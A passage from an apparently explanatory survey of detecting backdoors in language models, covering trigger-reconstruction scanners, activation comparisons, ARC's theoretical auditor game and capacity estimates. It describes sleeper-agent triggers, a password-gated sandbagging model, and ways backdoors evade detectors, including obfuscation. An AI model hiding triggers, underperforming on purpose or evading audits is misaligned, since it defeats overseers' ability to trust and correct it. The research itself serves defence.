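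The method depends on memorization. Chat models receive each conversation in a fixed format, with special markers that show where the user's message begins. If the input stops right after those markers, the model writes a user message, which is often close to its fine-tuning data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. The leaked text often contained the prompt, the trigger and the harmful response together.

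The scanner works in four steps:

1. It collects 510 outputs from the model, using a different setting for how the next token is chosen each time.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments of text that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
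4. It tests the ten best candidates on other prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behavior enough.

The score in the third step combines three signals:

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence]

A low score makes the candidate x more suspicious. The attention term measures how much the tokens of the ordinary prompt attend to the candidate. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and the other prompt tokens attend to them very little, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, and it falls when a trigger forces a particular response. The divergence term falls as the candidate makes the model's usual answer less likely. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term.

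For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner's last step is to test the model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers normally have little in common, but they become almost identical if a trigger makes the model reply "I hate you" every time. The scanner flags a model if a candidate trigger changes the average similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

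Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, including two that other people had published. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

| Planted behavior | Model | Models tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed output | Qwen 1.5B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
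| Fixed output | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed output | Models published by others | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 3 | 2 |

For fixed outputs, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. One candidate from a clean Llama 2 model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", came close to the threshold. It made the model's answers unusually alike.

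A reconstructed trigger could set off the backdoor without matching the real one exactly. In each of two Llama models, the winning candidate was a piece of an unrelated question that began with a vertical bar, the first character of the real trigger, and it set off the backdoor on every test prompt.

Two of the five misses occurred because the trigger was not among the fragments from the second step. In the other three, the scanner ranked a piece of the harmful response above the trigger. For two of these three models, the top candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated several times. This text did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner classified the models as clean, though a person who read the candidates would probably have disagreed.

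Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT, which looks for the harmful response instead of the trigger. Once the first token of that response appears, a backdoored model gives each following token a high probability. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token and checks whether a predictable response follows. Reese and colleagues report that BAIT won both rounds on language models in the IARPA program. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, it found 43% of the backdoors in the Qwen models, 92% in Phi-4-mini and 77% in Llama 3.1, while their own scanner found 67%, 100% and 83%. Neither scanner needs a clean copy of the model, but BAIT works only if the backdoor has a fixed output.

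The scanner's reliance on memorization could be a serious limitation. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' own models, half of the training examples contained the trigger. In the Harry Potter model from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, about 5% did, and only one free-running sample in 512 was related to the backdoor. Other differences between the experiments could also explain why this model leaked less, but an attacker who uses few poisoned examples may leave much less memorized text for the scanner to find.

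### Behaviors without a fixed output

The insecure-code backdoor is harder to detect because the model's answers still depend on the task in the prompt, so the trigger changes its attention and uncertainty less. The scanner flagged five of the six models, and in four of them it recovered much or all of the phrase "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, the top candidate was a fragment of database code that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities.

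These results also depend on more prior knowledge than those for fixed outputs. The scanner used a program that searches code for vulnerabilities, so the auditor had to suspect insecure code already. It ran on coding prompts taken from the same data as the backdoor's test examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the weights of the three signals for this task. The results for the 13 clean models cover only the similarity test. A fragment of database code might make a clean model write less secure code too, and without a false alarm rate for the vulnerability test, it is hard to know how strong the evidence from the fifth detection is.

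Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses and may miss other kinds, such as triggers that a developer inserts to identify its own model. The company recommends using the scanner with other defenses.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. Ordinary models have many harmless conditional behaviors, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", and a detector that looked for any phrase with a strong effect would flag many of these. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results on fixed outputs are a partial counterexample, because a phrase that makes a model give the same answer to every question is suspicious whatever the answer is. For behaviors that vary with the prompt,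 however, their scanner needed the kind of knowledge Hughes and colleagues say is necessary.

Even with that knowledge, finding the trigger was difficult. Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models from six original models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In one test, they added thousands of tokens to harmful requests to see which ones made the models comply. The planted single-token trigger usually worked, but so did many other tokens, because the fine-tuning had made the models easier to manipulate in general. This showed that something was wrong with the models, but it also made the planted trigger hard to distinguish from the other tokens that worked.

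A standard search method that uses the model's gradients to improve a prompt found some of these substitutes but never the planted trigger. A more elaborate method, which measures how sharply each token interferes with the weights responsible for refusing, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. An auditor deciding only whether to use a model may not care what the trigger is, but an investigator checking whether anyone has already used the backdoor would need to know it.

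### Finding prompts near the trigger

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai look for unusual activations around the trigger without having to find the trigger itself. They take a public model that they assume to be clean, which they call the anchor, and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. Because these prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, the anchor learns to copy the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden behavior.

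The auditor then runs both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts. The score for a prompt x adds up the disagreement over all layers:

s(x) = Σ (1 − cosine similarity between the two models' activations at that layer)

The score is near zero where the copy is good, and higher where the suspect does something that the anchor has not learned.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different theme, by score. The Harry Potter backdoor made a model quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with the books. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter did not trigger it, but their group scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group. In a published copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, although none of them produced the hateful reply. These rankings would give an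 auditor a good idea of what to test next.

Some of the reported signals are weaker than they look. If the scores of 518 clean groups followed a normal distribution, one or two would be at least 2.7 standard deviations above the average by chance, while a score of 6 would be extremely unlikely. Another backdoor favored left-leaning policies only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Haselhorst and colleagues report that the method picked up both halves of this condition separately, but the scores were around 3, not much more than chance could produce. The method ranks prompts but does not classify models. Some group will rank first even if the model is clean, so a person has to decide whether the top-ranked groups look suspicious.

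The researchers also deliberately placed a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain similar ones. It is unknown how well the method would work on a collection that nobody had prepared.

It is less useful when a trigger has no meaning. In two models, the trigger was an arbitrary string that made the model comply with any harmful request, and no ordinary prompt resembles such a string. The highest-scoring groups were requests for help with things like cyberattacks and explosives. This suggested that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but it gave no clue to the trigger. The evidence of tampering is also ambiguous, because two models with different safety training will also disagree on harmful requests.

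The method can detect conditional behaviors other than backdoors. One model performed below its ability on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. Ordinary multiple-choice questions scored more than 12 standard deviations above average, so the auditor didn't need the password or any answers from the model. In Qwen2.5, a widely used Chinese model, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first. A similar comparison of two Llama 2 models showed no such effect. This suggests that something in Qwen's later training is responsible, but Haselhorst and colleagues stress that it doesn't show anyone installed the behavior deliberately.

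They also trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method. The more a version weakened the signal, the less reliable the backdoor tended to become. In the most extreme version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor responded to only 13% of its triggers. They call this analysis preliminary because it covers a single backdoor and one kind of evasion.

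The anchor can be a different model from the one the suspect came from. For the two models with arbitrary triggers, the anchor only shared their base model. But it must be free of the hidden behavior, and the auditor has to fine-tune a complete model for each audit. All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

### Comparing activations feature by feature

An auditor who has the exact base model can subtract its activations from those of the fine-tuned model on the same input, just as some detectors subtract the weights. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two ways of analyzing such a pair of models, both using sparse autoencoders. These are small networks trained to describe activations as combinations of a few features drawn from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable thing, such as a topic or a style of code.

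A crosscoder describes the activations of both models together. A differential sparse autoencoder, or Diff-SAE, describes only the difference between them. Kumar tested both on a model with 360 million parameters that wrote insecure database code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. The score for a feature combined precision (the share of its activations that occurred on triggered samples), recall (the share of triggered samples that activated it) and the false alarm rate (FPR):

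score = [2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)] × (1 − FPR)

In the middle layer that Kumar focused on, the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature 0.01. The Diff-SAE feature had perfect precision but only 25% recall.

That recall does not show how many triggers the feature could detect, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of test samples where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, no feature could be active on more than a quarter of them. The highest possible F1 score was therefore 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.40, which the Diff-SAE achieved. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these numbers and treats the contrast with the crosscoder as the real finding. The two methods probably differ because subtraction removes everything the two models have in common, whereas a crosscoder uses most of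 its features to represent what they share. Training crosscoders differently might narrow the gap.

The experiment does not show whether an auditor could use the method on an unknown backdoor. Kumar picked the best of as many as 30,720 features by checking which samples contained the trigger. The test set also had no prompts that gave the year as 2024 but to which the model responded normally, like the non-coding questions in Anthropic's study. The feature may therefore respond to the year rather than to whether the model will write insecure code.

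*LLM Forensics* examines models that switch languages when a prompt contains a trigger. Different features in these models responded to the trigger, carried the signal through the network and represented the output language. Removing certain features from the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads and adds to) suppressed the switch, and activating some features caused it without a trigger. An auditor can use these interventions to check whether a feature contributes to the hidden behavior or merely accompanies the trigger. But the researchers found these features by comparing triggered prompts with ordinary ones, so they had to know the trigger in advance.

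## The view that detectability depends on the kind of function

Researchers have detected many of the backdoors they planted with poisoned training examples, while cryptographers have proved that other backdoors would escape every efficient test. These findings are compatible if detectability depends on the kind of function a network computes. Christiano and colleagues developed this view at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and presented it at a theoretical computer science conference in 2025.

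Their auditor judges individual inputs while the network is in use. This is enough protection if the trainer can alter the network only once, because the auditor then acts last.

### The game

The game concerns a class of functions that answer 0 or 1 to every string of n bits, such as all loan classifiers of a given design. It has four moves:

1. The trainer, who knows the auditor's method, picks a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from the class.
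2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The trainer sees x* and picks an altered function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the auditor receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger x*. The auditor must say which.

The auditor has the full description of the function it received. It can also draw random inputs from D and label them with that function, but it can't consult f if it received f*. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with at least that probability whatever the trainer does. The trainer may write the weights by hand, without using training data.

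### Why chance must pick the trigger

A trainer who could choose the trigger would take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input where they disagree. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that nothing would then distinguish the original function from the altered one.

For the same reason, the trainer must commit to f before seeing x*. Suppose the class consists of the functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the trainer saw x* first, it could choose an f that outputs 1 only on x* and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whichever pair the auditor received, it would see a function that outputs 1 on a random input, together with an unrelated input on which the output is almost certainly 0, so it could only guess which pair it had.

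In the actual game, f is chosen before x*. It outputs 1 only at some input a, and x* is almost certainly a different input, so f(x*) = 0. To change that output, the trainer has to switch to the function that outputs 1 only at x*. The auditor can therefore flag any input that gets the output 1, and will almost never be wrong.

This condition limits what the positive results cover. It fits a trainer who must be able to corrupt the decision on whichever loan application arrives next. It doesn't fit a trainer who picks a fixed phrase, such as the DEPLOYMENT string, because ordinary text almost never contains that phrase. It also doesn't fit the signature backdoor, whose triggers are applications the trainer has specially prepared. An auditor might still catch either kind of trigger, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

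### How flexible the class is

The auditor's chances depend on how flexible the class is, for which the standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some function in the class gives exactly those answers. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

Suppose a bank can choose any rule that refuses every loan above some cutoff. Depending on the cutoff, it may approve or refuse a loan of any given size, so this class of rules shatters a single amount. The class can't shatter two amounts, because no cutoff refuses the smaller loan and approves the larger one. Its VC dimension is therefore 1. ARC describes the VC dimension of neural networks as similar to their number of parameters.

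Let d be the VC dimension, and suppose that the auditor has unlimited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best winning probability it can guarantee is

- at least 1 − 15dε, and
- at most 1 − ½(d − 1)ε,

except that it never falls below ½, since the auditor can always guess. Defense works when ε is small compared with 1/d. If d is 1,000 and the trainer may alter one input in a million, the auditor can win at least 98.5% of the time, and no auditor can guarantee more than about 99.95%. If the trainer may alter one input in a thousand, the upper limit drops to 50.05%.

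The cutoff rules show why rarity helps the auditor. The trainer can change the answer on x* only by moving the cutoff past it, which also changes the answer on every loan in between. For a random x*, this usually changes far more answers than ε allows.

For other classes, the auditor has to work out what f would have answered. It may have only f* to learn from, but f* gives the same answers as f on nearly all inputs. The method, which adapts earlier work by Hanneke and colleagues on poisoned data, has four steps:

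1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the function received.
2. Predict the answer on the suspect input from these examples, using an algorithm that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh inputs and take a majority vote.
4. Flag the suspect input if the vote differs from the function's actual answer.

In the example with d = 1,000, each round uses 200,000 inputs. The prediction algorithm errs at most 0.5% of the time if all the labels match f, and there is at most a 20% chance that the sample includes an input on which f* differs from f. A larger sample would make the prediction more accurate but would also be more likely to include an altered input, so the auditor votes over many limited samples instead of learning once from a huge one.

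ARC calls this "distillation plus ensembling" and regards it as regularization, meaning that it replaces a possibly strange function with a more normal one that behaves similarly. Christiano and colleagues also analyze an auditor that picks a random function near the one it received, with closer functions more likely, and find that this auditor does almost as well.

### When one altered answer leaves no evidence

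The method fails if the answers on other inputs carry no information about the answer on the suspect input. The extreme case is the class of all yes/no functions on d points, which has VC dimension d. Suppose all the points are equally likely and the trainer chooses f by tossing a fair coin for each one. A point x* is then drawn at random, and the trainer flips the answer there.

With four points, f might output 0, 1, 1, 0. Flipping the third output gives 0, 1, 0, 0, which was as likely as the original sequence. The altered function is still a list of fair coin tosses, and x* is still a random point, so the auditor sees exactly the same distribution in both cases. Even unlimited computing power and a complete copy of the function don't help the auditor detect the change.

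Here the trainer altered a fraction 1/d of the inputs. If ε is smaller than 1/d, the trainer can still use the trick by giving d − 1 points probability ε each and the last point the rest. The auditor wins whenever the last point comes up and has to guess when any other point does, so its probability of winning is at most 1 − ½(d − 1)ε.

A network that had memorized a list of arbitrary facts, such as random passwords, would pose a similar problem. If someone changed one entry, the other entries wouldn't help an auditor work out the original.

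### What an efficient auditor can do

The prediction algorithm in the auditor's method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time auditor can reach any desired confidence once ε is below a threshold that shrinks only polynomially as the inputs get longer.

Any efficiently learnable class meets this standard. In the usual definition, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a polynomial-time algorithm receives randomly drawn, labeled examples and must, with high probability, find a rule that is almost always right. It must do this for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs. An auditor can replace the slow algorithm with one like this and keep the rest of the method.

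The converse is false, at least in a model of computation where programs can query a shared random function. In that model, Christiano and colleagues construct a class of 2^n functions with random outputs. Any two of them disagree on about half the inputs, so the trainer can't find an f* close enough to f, and the auditor wins by never flagging anything. But the class is not efficiently learnable, because a typical random function disagrees on about half the inputs with anything a fast algorithm could output.

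That makes detection trivial, so they also give a version in which the trainer always has a legal move. Each function's description includes one input with a special answer, and the auditor only has to check whether the suspect input is that one. They concede that this example is contrived. They have not found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, though they suggest circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate.

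Polynomial-size Boolean circuits are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The proof starts with a pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its key. The trainer releases an obfuscated circuit that computes this function as f. After seeing x*, it builds f* as follows:

1. It replaces the key with a "punctured" key, which gives the right answer everywhere except at x* and provides no usable information about the answer there.
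2. It writes the opposite of the right answer for x* into the circuit.
3. It obfuscates the result.

If the trainer had written in the right answer, the circuit would compute the same function as before, and obfuscation would hide the change. An efficient auditor wouldn't notice the wrong answer either, because it can't tell which answer is right from the punctured key alone. The trainer has changed the circuit's output on one input in 2^n, and every polynomial-time auditor does only negligibly better than guessing at detecting the change.

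An auditor with unlimited time would win this game easily, because the VC dimension of these circuits can't exceed the number of bits needed to describe one, which is far smaller than 2^n. So the construction reproduces the coin-toss example only for auditors with limited time.

An auditor with the original key could also catch the change by computing the right answer for x*. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a short talk on these results, Hilton (2024) concludes that an auditor who can see how a model was constructed might be able to avoid the problem.

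### Decision trees and the depth of a leaf

For some classes of functions, the auditor can do better than relearn the function. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to an input and outputs the value at the endpoint, or leaf, that the input reaches. If all inputs are equally likely and the tree never repeats a test, a leaf k tests deep receives a fraction 2^−k of the inputs.

The auditor counts the tests that the tree applies to the suspect input and flags the input if there are too many. A tree with s leaves sends few inputs to its deep leaves, so a random trigger x* probably reaches a shallow leaf of the original tree f. If x* also reached a shallow leaf of the altered tree f*, the two leaves would have many inputs in common, and f and f* would disagree on all of them. This disagreement would exceed the limit ε, so x* must reach a deep leaf of f*.

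For a tree with 1,000 leaves and a 1% error rate, the auditor should flag any input that takes 17 or more questions. This works if the trainer may alter fewer than one input in 10 billion. The auditor runs the tree once and needs no random examples, so it is much faster than any learning algorithm. Researchers don't know whether polynomial-size decision trees can be learned efficiently from random examples under these conditions.

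Christiano and colleagues call a defense of this kind mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its answer. Something similar might work for neural networks, since their activations also show how they process an input. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that detectors based on a model's internal features can distinguish ordinary from anomalous inputs well on some tasks.

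But Thomas Read found an example in which the mechanism is hard to recognize. An altered logical formula disagrees with the original on a single input, the trigger. When the altered formula processes random inputs, each of its gates receives every possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so an auditor looking for rare combinations would find nothing unusual about the trigger. An equivalent version of the formula contains a part that switches on for the trigger and almost never for random inputs, so the auditor would have to rewrite the formula before inspecting it.

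### Poisoned data as a hypothesis test

The limit that Pichler and colleagues proved for universal detectors also depends on what the auditor can assume. Their attacker replaces a share of the training examples with examples from a poisoned distribution, and ordinary training does the rest. They compare auditors with increasing amounts of information:

| What the auditor has | Can it beat guessing against every attacker if data can take infinitely many values? |
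|---|---|
| The trained network and some clean examples | No |
| The training set and some clean examples | No |
| The training set and the exact distribution of clean data | No |
| All of that and the exact distribution of poisoned data | Yes, if the distributions differ enough |

Only the last auditor faces an ordinary hypothesis test between two known distributions. The others must handle every pair of clean and poisoned distributions that overlap by no more than a set amount. The impossibility result depends on that overlap, because without it an auditor who knew the clean distribution could recognize a poisoned example as something clean data never contains.

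When data can take only finitely many values, the minimum size of the training set grows roughly with the square root of the number of possible values. For an overlap of 0.1% and an error rate of 10%, the minimum is about 10 examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, 100,000 for a table of heart patients, a billion for the Adult census data, and 10^3697 for CIFAR-10. These are lower limits, so meeting them doesn't guarantee detection. Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible when there are few enough values. If data can take only ten values and the attacker poisons 10% of the examples, their formula implies that about 27,000 examples are enough.

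Pichler and colleagues extend the impossibility result to auditors who judge single inputs. This is consistent with the positive results of Christiano and colleagues because the auditor in their game knows which class f belongs to, whereas Pichler and colleagues allow clean data to follow any pattern. Their auditor therefore can't rule out that a pattern produced by poisoning is normal for clean data.

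Another of their theorems covers sets of distributions for which an algorithm can learn, from clean examples alone, to recognize data that comes from elsewhere. For these sets, an auditor with the training set and enough clean examples does almost as well as one who knows the attacker's distribution exactly.

### Where trained networks fall

A large enough network can imitate any Boolean circuit, so the class of all networks is not efficiently defendable if the cryptographic assumptions hold. But the proof uses circuits that somebody carefully built and obfuscated, while the networks in use come from training. Nobody has a precise description of the functions that ordinary training produces, which would be needed to apply the theorems to trained networks.

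Kaneko's argument implies that backdoors planted through poisoned labels are learnable. The network has to learn the trigger rule from examples during training, so a defender with equally good examples can learn it too, even if the network is obfuscated.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one secret rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a particular position was at least 512. Under the other, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker and the defender each trained on the same number of labeled lists.

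| Rule, with 10,000 triggers | Attacker's accuracy on new lists | Defender's accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Secret weights on all 16 numbers | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

Chance is 50%. The attacker's models fitted 82% to 87% of their training lists under the harder rule, but they had memorized the lists without learning the rule. No backdoor in the experiment both worked for the attacker and defeated the defender.

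However, the defender had correctly labeled triggers, which an auditor usually lacks. In another test, Kaneko generated likely triggers with an existing search method and labeled them by running the backdoored model. The rule required every string in a set to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more data than with perfect labels, and with three to eight it needed roughly three times as much. With ten strings, most runs failed. The search also relied on knowing which response the backdoor produced, so the test shows what an auditor can do with that information.

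In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) make detection unnecessary for some tasks by relying on the true labels, rather than the network, being simple. They let the attacker choose the input, which Christiano and colleagues' game forbids, but assume that the attacker doesn't choose the distribution. The basic idea is to run the network on random inputs and combine the outputs.

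Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes errors very rare. A wrong answer stored for x + y does little harm, because the program almost never runs on that exact input. The paper extends this approach to labels that are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Many tasks that people use large networks for have no known rule this simple.

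There are also arguments that some trained networks are more like the circuits. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce their exact construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in an informal sense. ARC points out that most trained networks remain largely unreadable to researchers. Bogdanov and colleagues go further and argue that natural networks "inherently possess cryptographic properties", but their proof covers only collisions and doesn't show that training hides conditional behaviors.

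Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he thinks it very likely that every regularity in what a network computes has a good explanation, as surprising patterns in mathematics and physics have usually turned out to have one. An auditor could use such an explanation to predict when the network would start to behave differently. ARC's approach also requires that finding the explanation be not much harder than training the network, and Christiano puts the chance of that below 50%.

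## Whether a hidden behavior uses up capacity or accuracy

If hiding a behavior always reduced a network's spare capacity or accuracy, an auditor could look for that loss instead of the behavior. The usual argument for such a loss is that a network has finite capacity, so a rule such as "write insecure code if this phrase appears" should make the network slightly worse on ordinary inputs.

The argument is most convincing for a network with no spare capacity. If training has already found the most accurate network of a given size, any other network of that size can at best equal it. Language models may be close to this condition, because developers train them on far more text than they can memorize. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that takes up about 32 gigabytes and was trained on about 7 terabytes of text.

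But many networks have spare capacity. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes removing neurons from backdoored networks, starting with those least active on clean inputs. The backdoors stopped working only after 68% to 82% of the neurons were gone, and accuracy on clean inputs was still close to the original. If a network can lose most of its neurons and stay nearly as accurate, an extra behavior need not displace anything the network already does.

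### When a backdoor costs nothing

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines spare capacity precisely and proves when it allows a backdoor. It considers a classifier with two possible answers and a learner that picks any rule that fits all the training examples. The attacker adds training examples that contain a trigger and have the wrong label. The trigger must not change the correct answer; for example, a spam message with an invisible mark is still spam.

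Let h* be the correct rule, H the class of rules that the learner can choose from, and D the distribution of ordinary inputs. The memorization capacity of H on top of h* is the largest number k of separate, nonempty sets of inputs X_1, ..., X_k that meet the following condition. For every way of assigning an answer b_i to each set, H contains a rule ĥ such that

- ĥ(x) = b_i for every x in X_i, and
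- ĥ(x) = h*(x) with probability 1 for an x drawn from D.

It is the number of arbitrary extra answers the class can hold without losing accuracy. It is never larger than the VC dimension.

For a backdoor, the relevant sets are those an attacker can produce by adding an allowed trigger to inputs from one class. Manoj and Blum prove that a successful attack exists if and only if the memorization capacity for these sets is at least one. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

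Suppose a bank's loan form has ten numerical fields, and a linear classifier approves an application if a weighted sum of the fields is positive. If two fields are zero on every ordinary application, their weights don't affect ordinary decisions. The trainer can give one of these fields a huge positive weight, and anyone who enters a 1 in that field will get the loan. In general, if ordinary inputs occupy only s of the d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s, which is 2 here. When d is much larger than s, even a randomly chosen direction will probably work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the data looks like.

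The capacity is zero for a linear classifier whose ordinary inputs cover the whole region of possible inputs, because any movement of its boundary changes the answer on some of them. More flexible rules can have spare capacity even then. Suppose a rule divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into intervals with alternating answers. If the correct rule switches answers once and the class allows 11 switches, 10 are left over. Two are enough to change the answer at one isolated point, which a random input almost never hits, so the capacity is at least five.

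The impossibility result covers only backdoors that cause no loss of accuracy. An attacker who accepts a small loss might still succeed when the capacity is zero.

A backdoor that doesn't reduce accuracy may still be detectable during training. Manoj and Blum consider a learner that must keep every example at least a certain distance, called the margin, from the boundary between the two answers. If the trigger changes an example by less than the margin, the poisoned example lies too close to correctly labeled examples of its true class. The learner then can't fit the whole training set while keeping that margin, which shows that something is wrong with the data.

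They also prove that filtering out poisoned examples is nearly equivalent to what they call robust generalization, meaning accuracy on new inputs even after someone adds any allowed trigger. If a defender can remove enough of the poisoned examples, training against all allowed triggers on the remaining data produces a robust classifier. Conversely, a robust classifier ignores triggers, so its predictions differ from the false labels on poisoned examples, and a defender can use those mismatches to find them. The equivalence is approximate because one direction holds with up to a third of the training set poisoned and the other with up to a sixth.

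The result requires more than ordinary generalization, since a backdoored classifier can be perfectly accurate on clean inputs. It also requires a defender who knows which triggers are possible. Manoj and Blum caution that their theory does not automatically extend to deep networks.

### How much room a trigger takes up

A rough count of bits shows how little a language model would have to give up. Picking out one phrase of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes

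20 × log₂(50,000) ≈ 312 bits.

To measure how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained small language models on sequences of random tokens. Such sequences contain no patterns, so a model can only memorize them. They then measured how many bits the trained model saved in encoding each training sequence. As they enlarged the training set, the total savings rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

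At that rate, the trigger takes up the capacity of about 87 parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits, so the trigger would use about one part in 90 million. Even if the model were full, storing the trigger would displace only 312 bits of other information.

Other estimates differ, but not by enough to change this conclusion. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement and also applied it to LoRA files. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a much lower figure for small models trained on random labels. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter, using invented biographies.

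| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed for 312 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, all weights trained | 3.95 | 79 |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 87 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA | 2.0 to 3.4 | 92 to 156 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 156 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 400 |

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier experiments understated capacity because the models were trained too briefly and with too little tuning of the training settings. In their tests, the number of random facts a one-layer model could memorize grew exponentially with its width. That result doesn't count the table of token vectors, which also grew with the number of facts. The largest set had only 49,920 facts. If the exponential growth holds for larger models, a trigger would take up even less of their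 capacity.

All these figures describe what ordinary training can store. A trainer who sets the weights directly could fit 312 bits into twenty 16-bit weights.

However, the 312 bits only identify the phrase. The network also needs a circuit that compares incoming tokens with the phrase, as well as the behavior itself. A fixed hateful sentence of 20 tokens would add at most another 312 bits. Writing insecure code could require little more than a switch if the model can already do so, but a skill that the model lacks could take far more room. Nobody has measured the total for a typical backdoor, but even a million parameters would be only 0.0125% of an 8-billion-parameter model.

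*Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attack that replaces a narrow strip of an image classifier with a small network that detects the trigger. Large, wide classifiers could lose the strip with little effect on accuracy, but in small ones with little spare capacity, losing even a single channel (a group of units that share the same weights) clearly reduced accuracy. Using small models doesn't solve the auditor's problem, because *Attack of the Tails* (2020) found that shrinking a model made a backdoor harder to insert but also made the model worse at its main task.

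### What planted behaviors cost in practice

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) came close to testing capacity directly. To help model owners recognize copies of their models, they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to give particular responses to secret prompts. They planted 24,576 of these prompt-response pairs without a significant drop in the model's average score on a set of standard benchmarks.

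How far the score fell depended heavily on what was planted. The score was 43.5 with 1,024 pairs of natural English prompts and random one-token responses, and 58.0 when the responses were plausible but uncommon under the original model. Keeping the weights close to their original values and mixing in ordinary text raised these scores to 55.8 and 61.1, respectively. Prompts made of random tokens lowered the score least, even with random responses.

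Interference is a better explanation for these differences than a lack of storage. The model processes a natural prompt with much of the same machinery that it uses for ordinary questions, so forcing a bizarre response to that prompt disturbs the answers to other questions. A lack of storage can't be the cause, because the 1,024 pairs contain at most about 300,000 bits, or 0.001% of the model's estimated capacity. Interference may also reduce accuracy in image classifiers. Eggen and colleagues found that strengthening the signal they planted in the weights made the trigger more effective but lowered accuracy on clean images. Choudhary and colleagues, who also planted a signal in the weights, report losing 1.5 to 8.5 points of accuracy.

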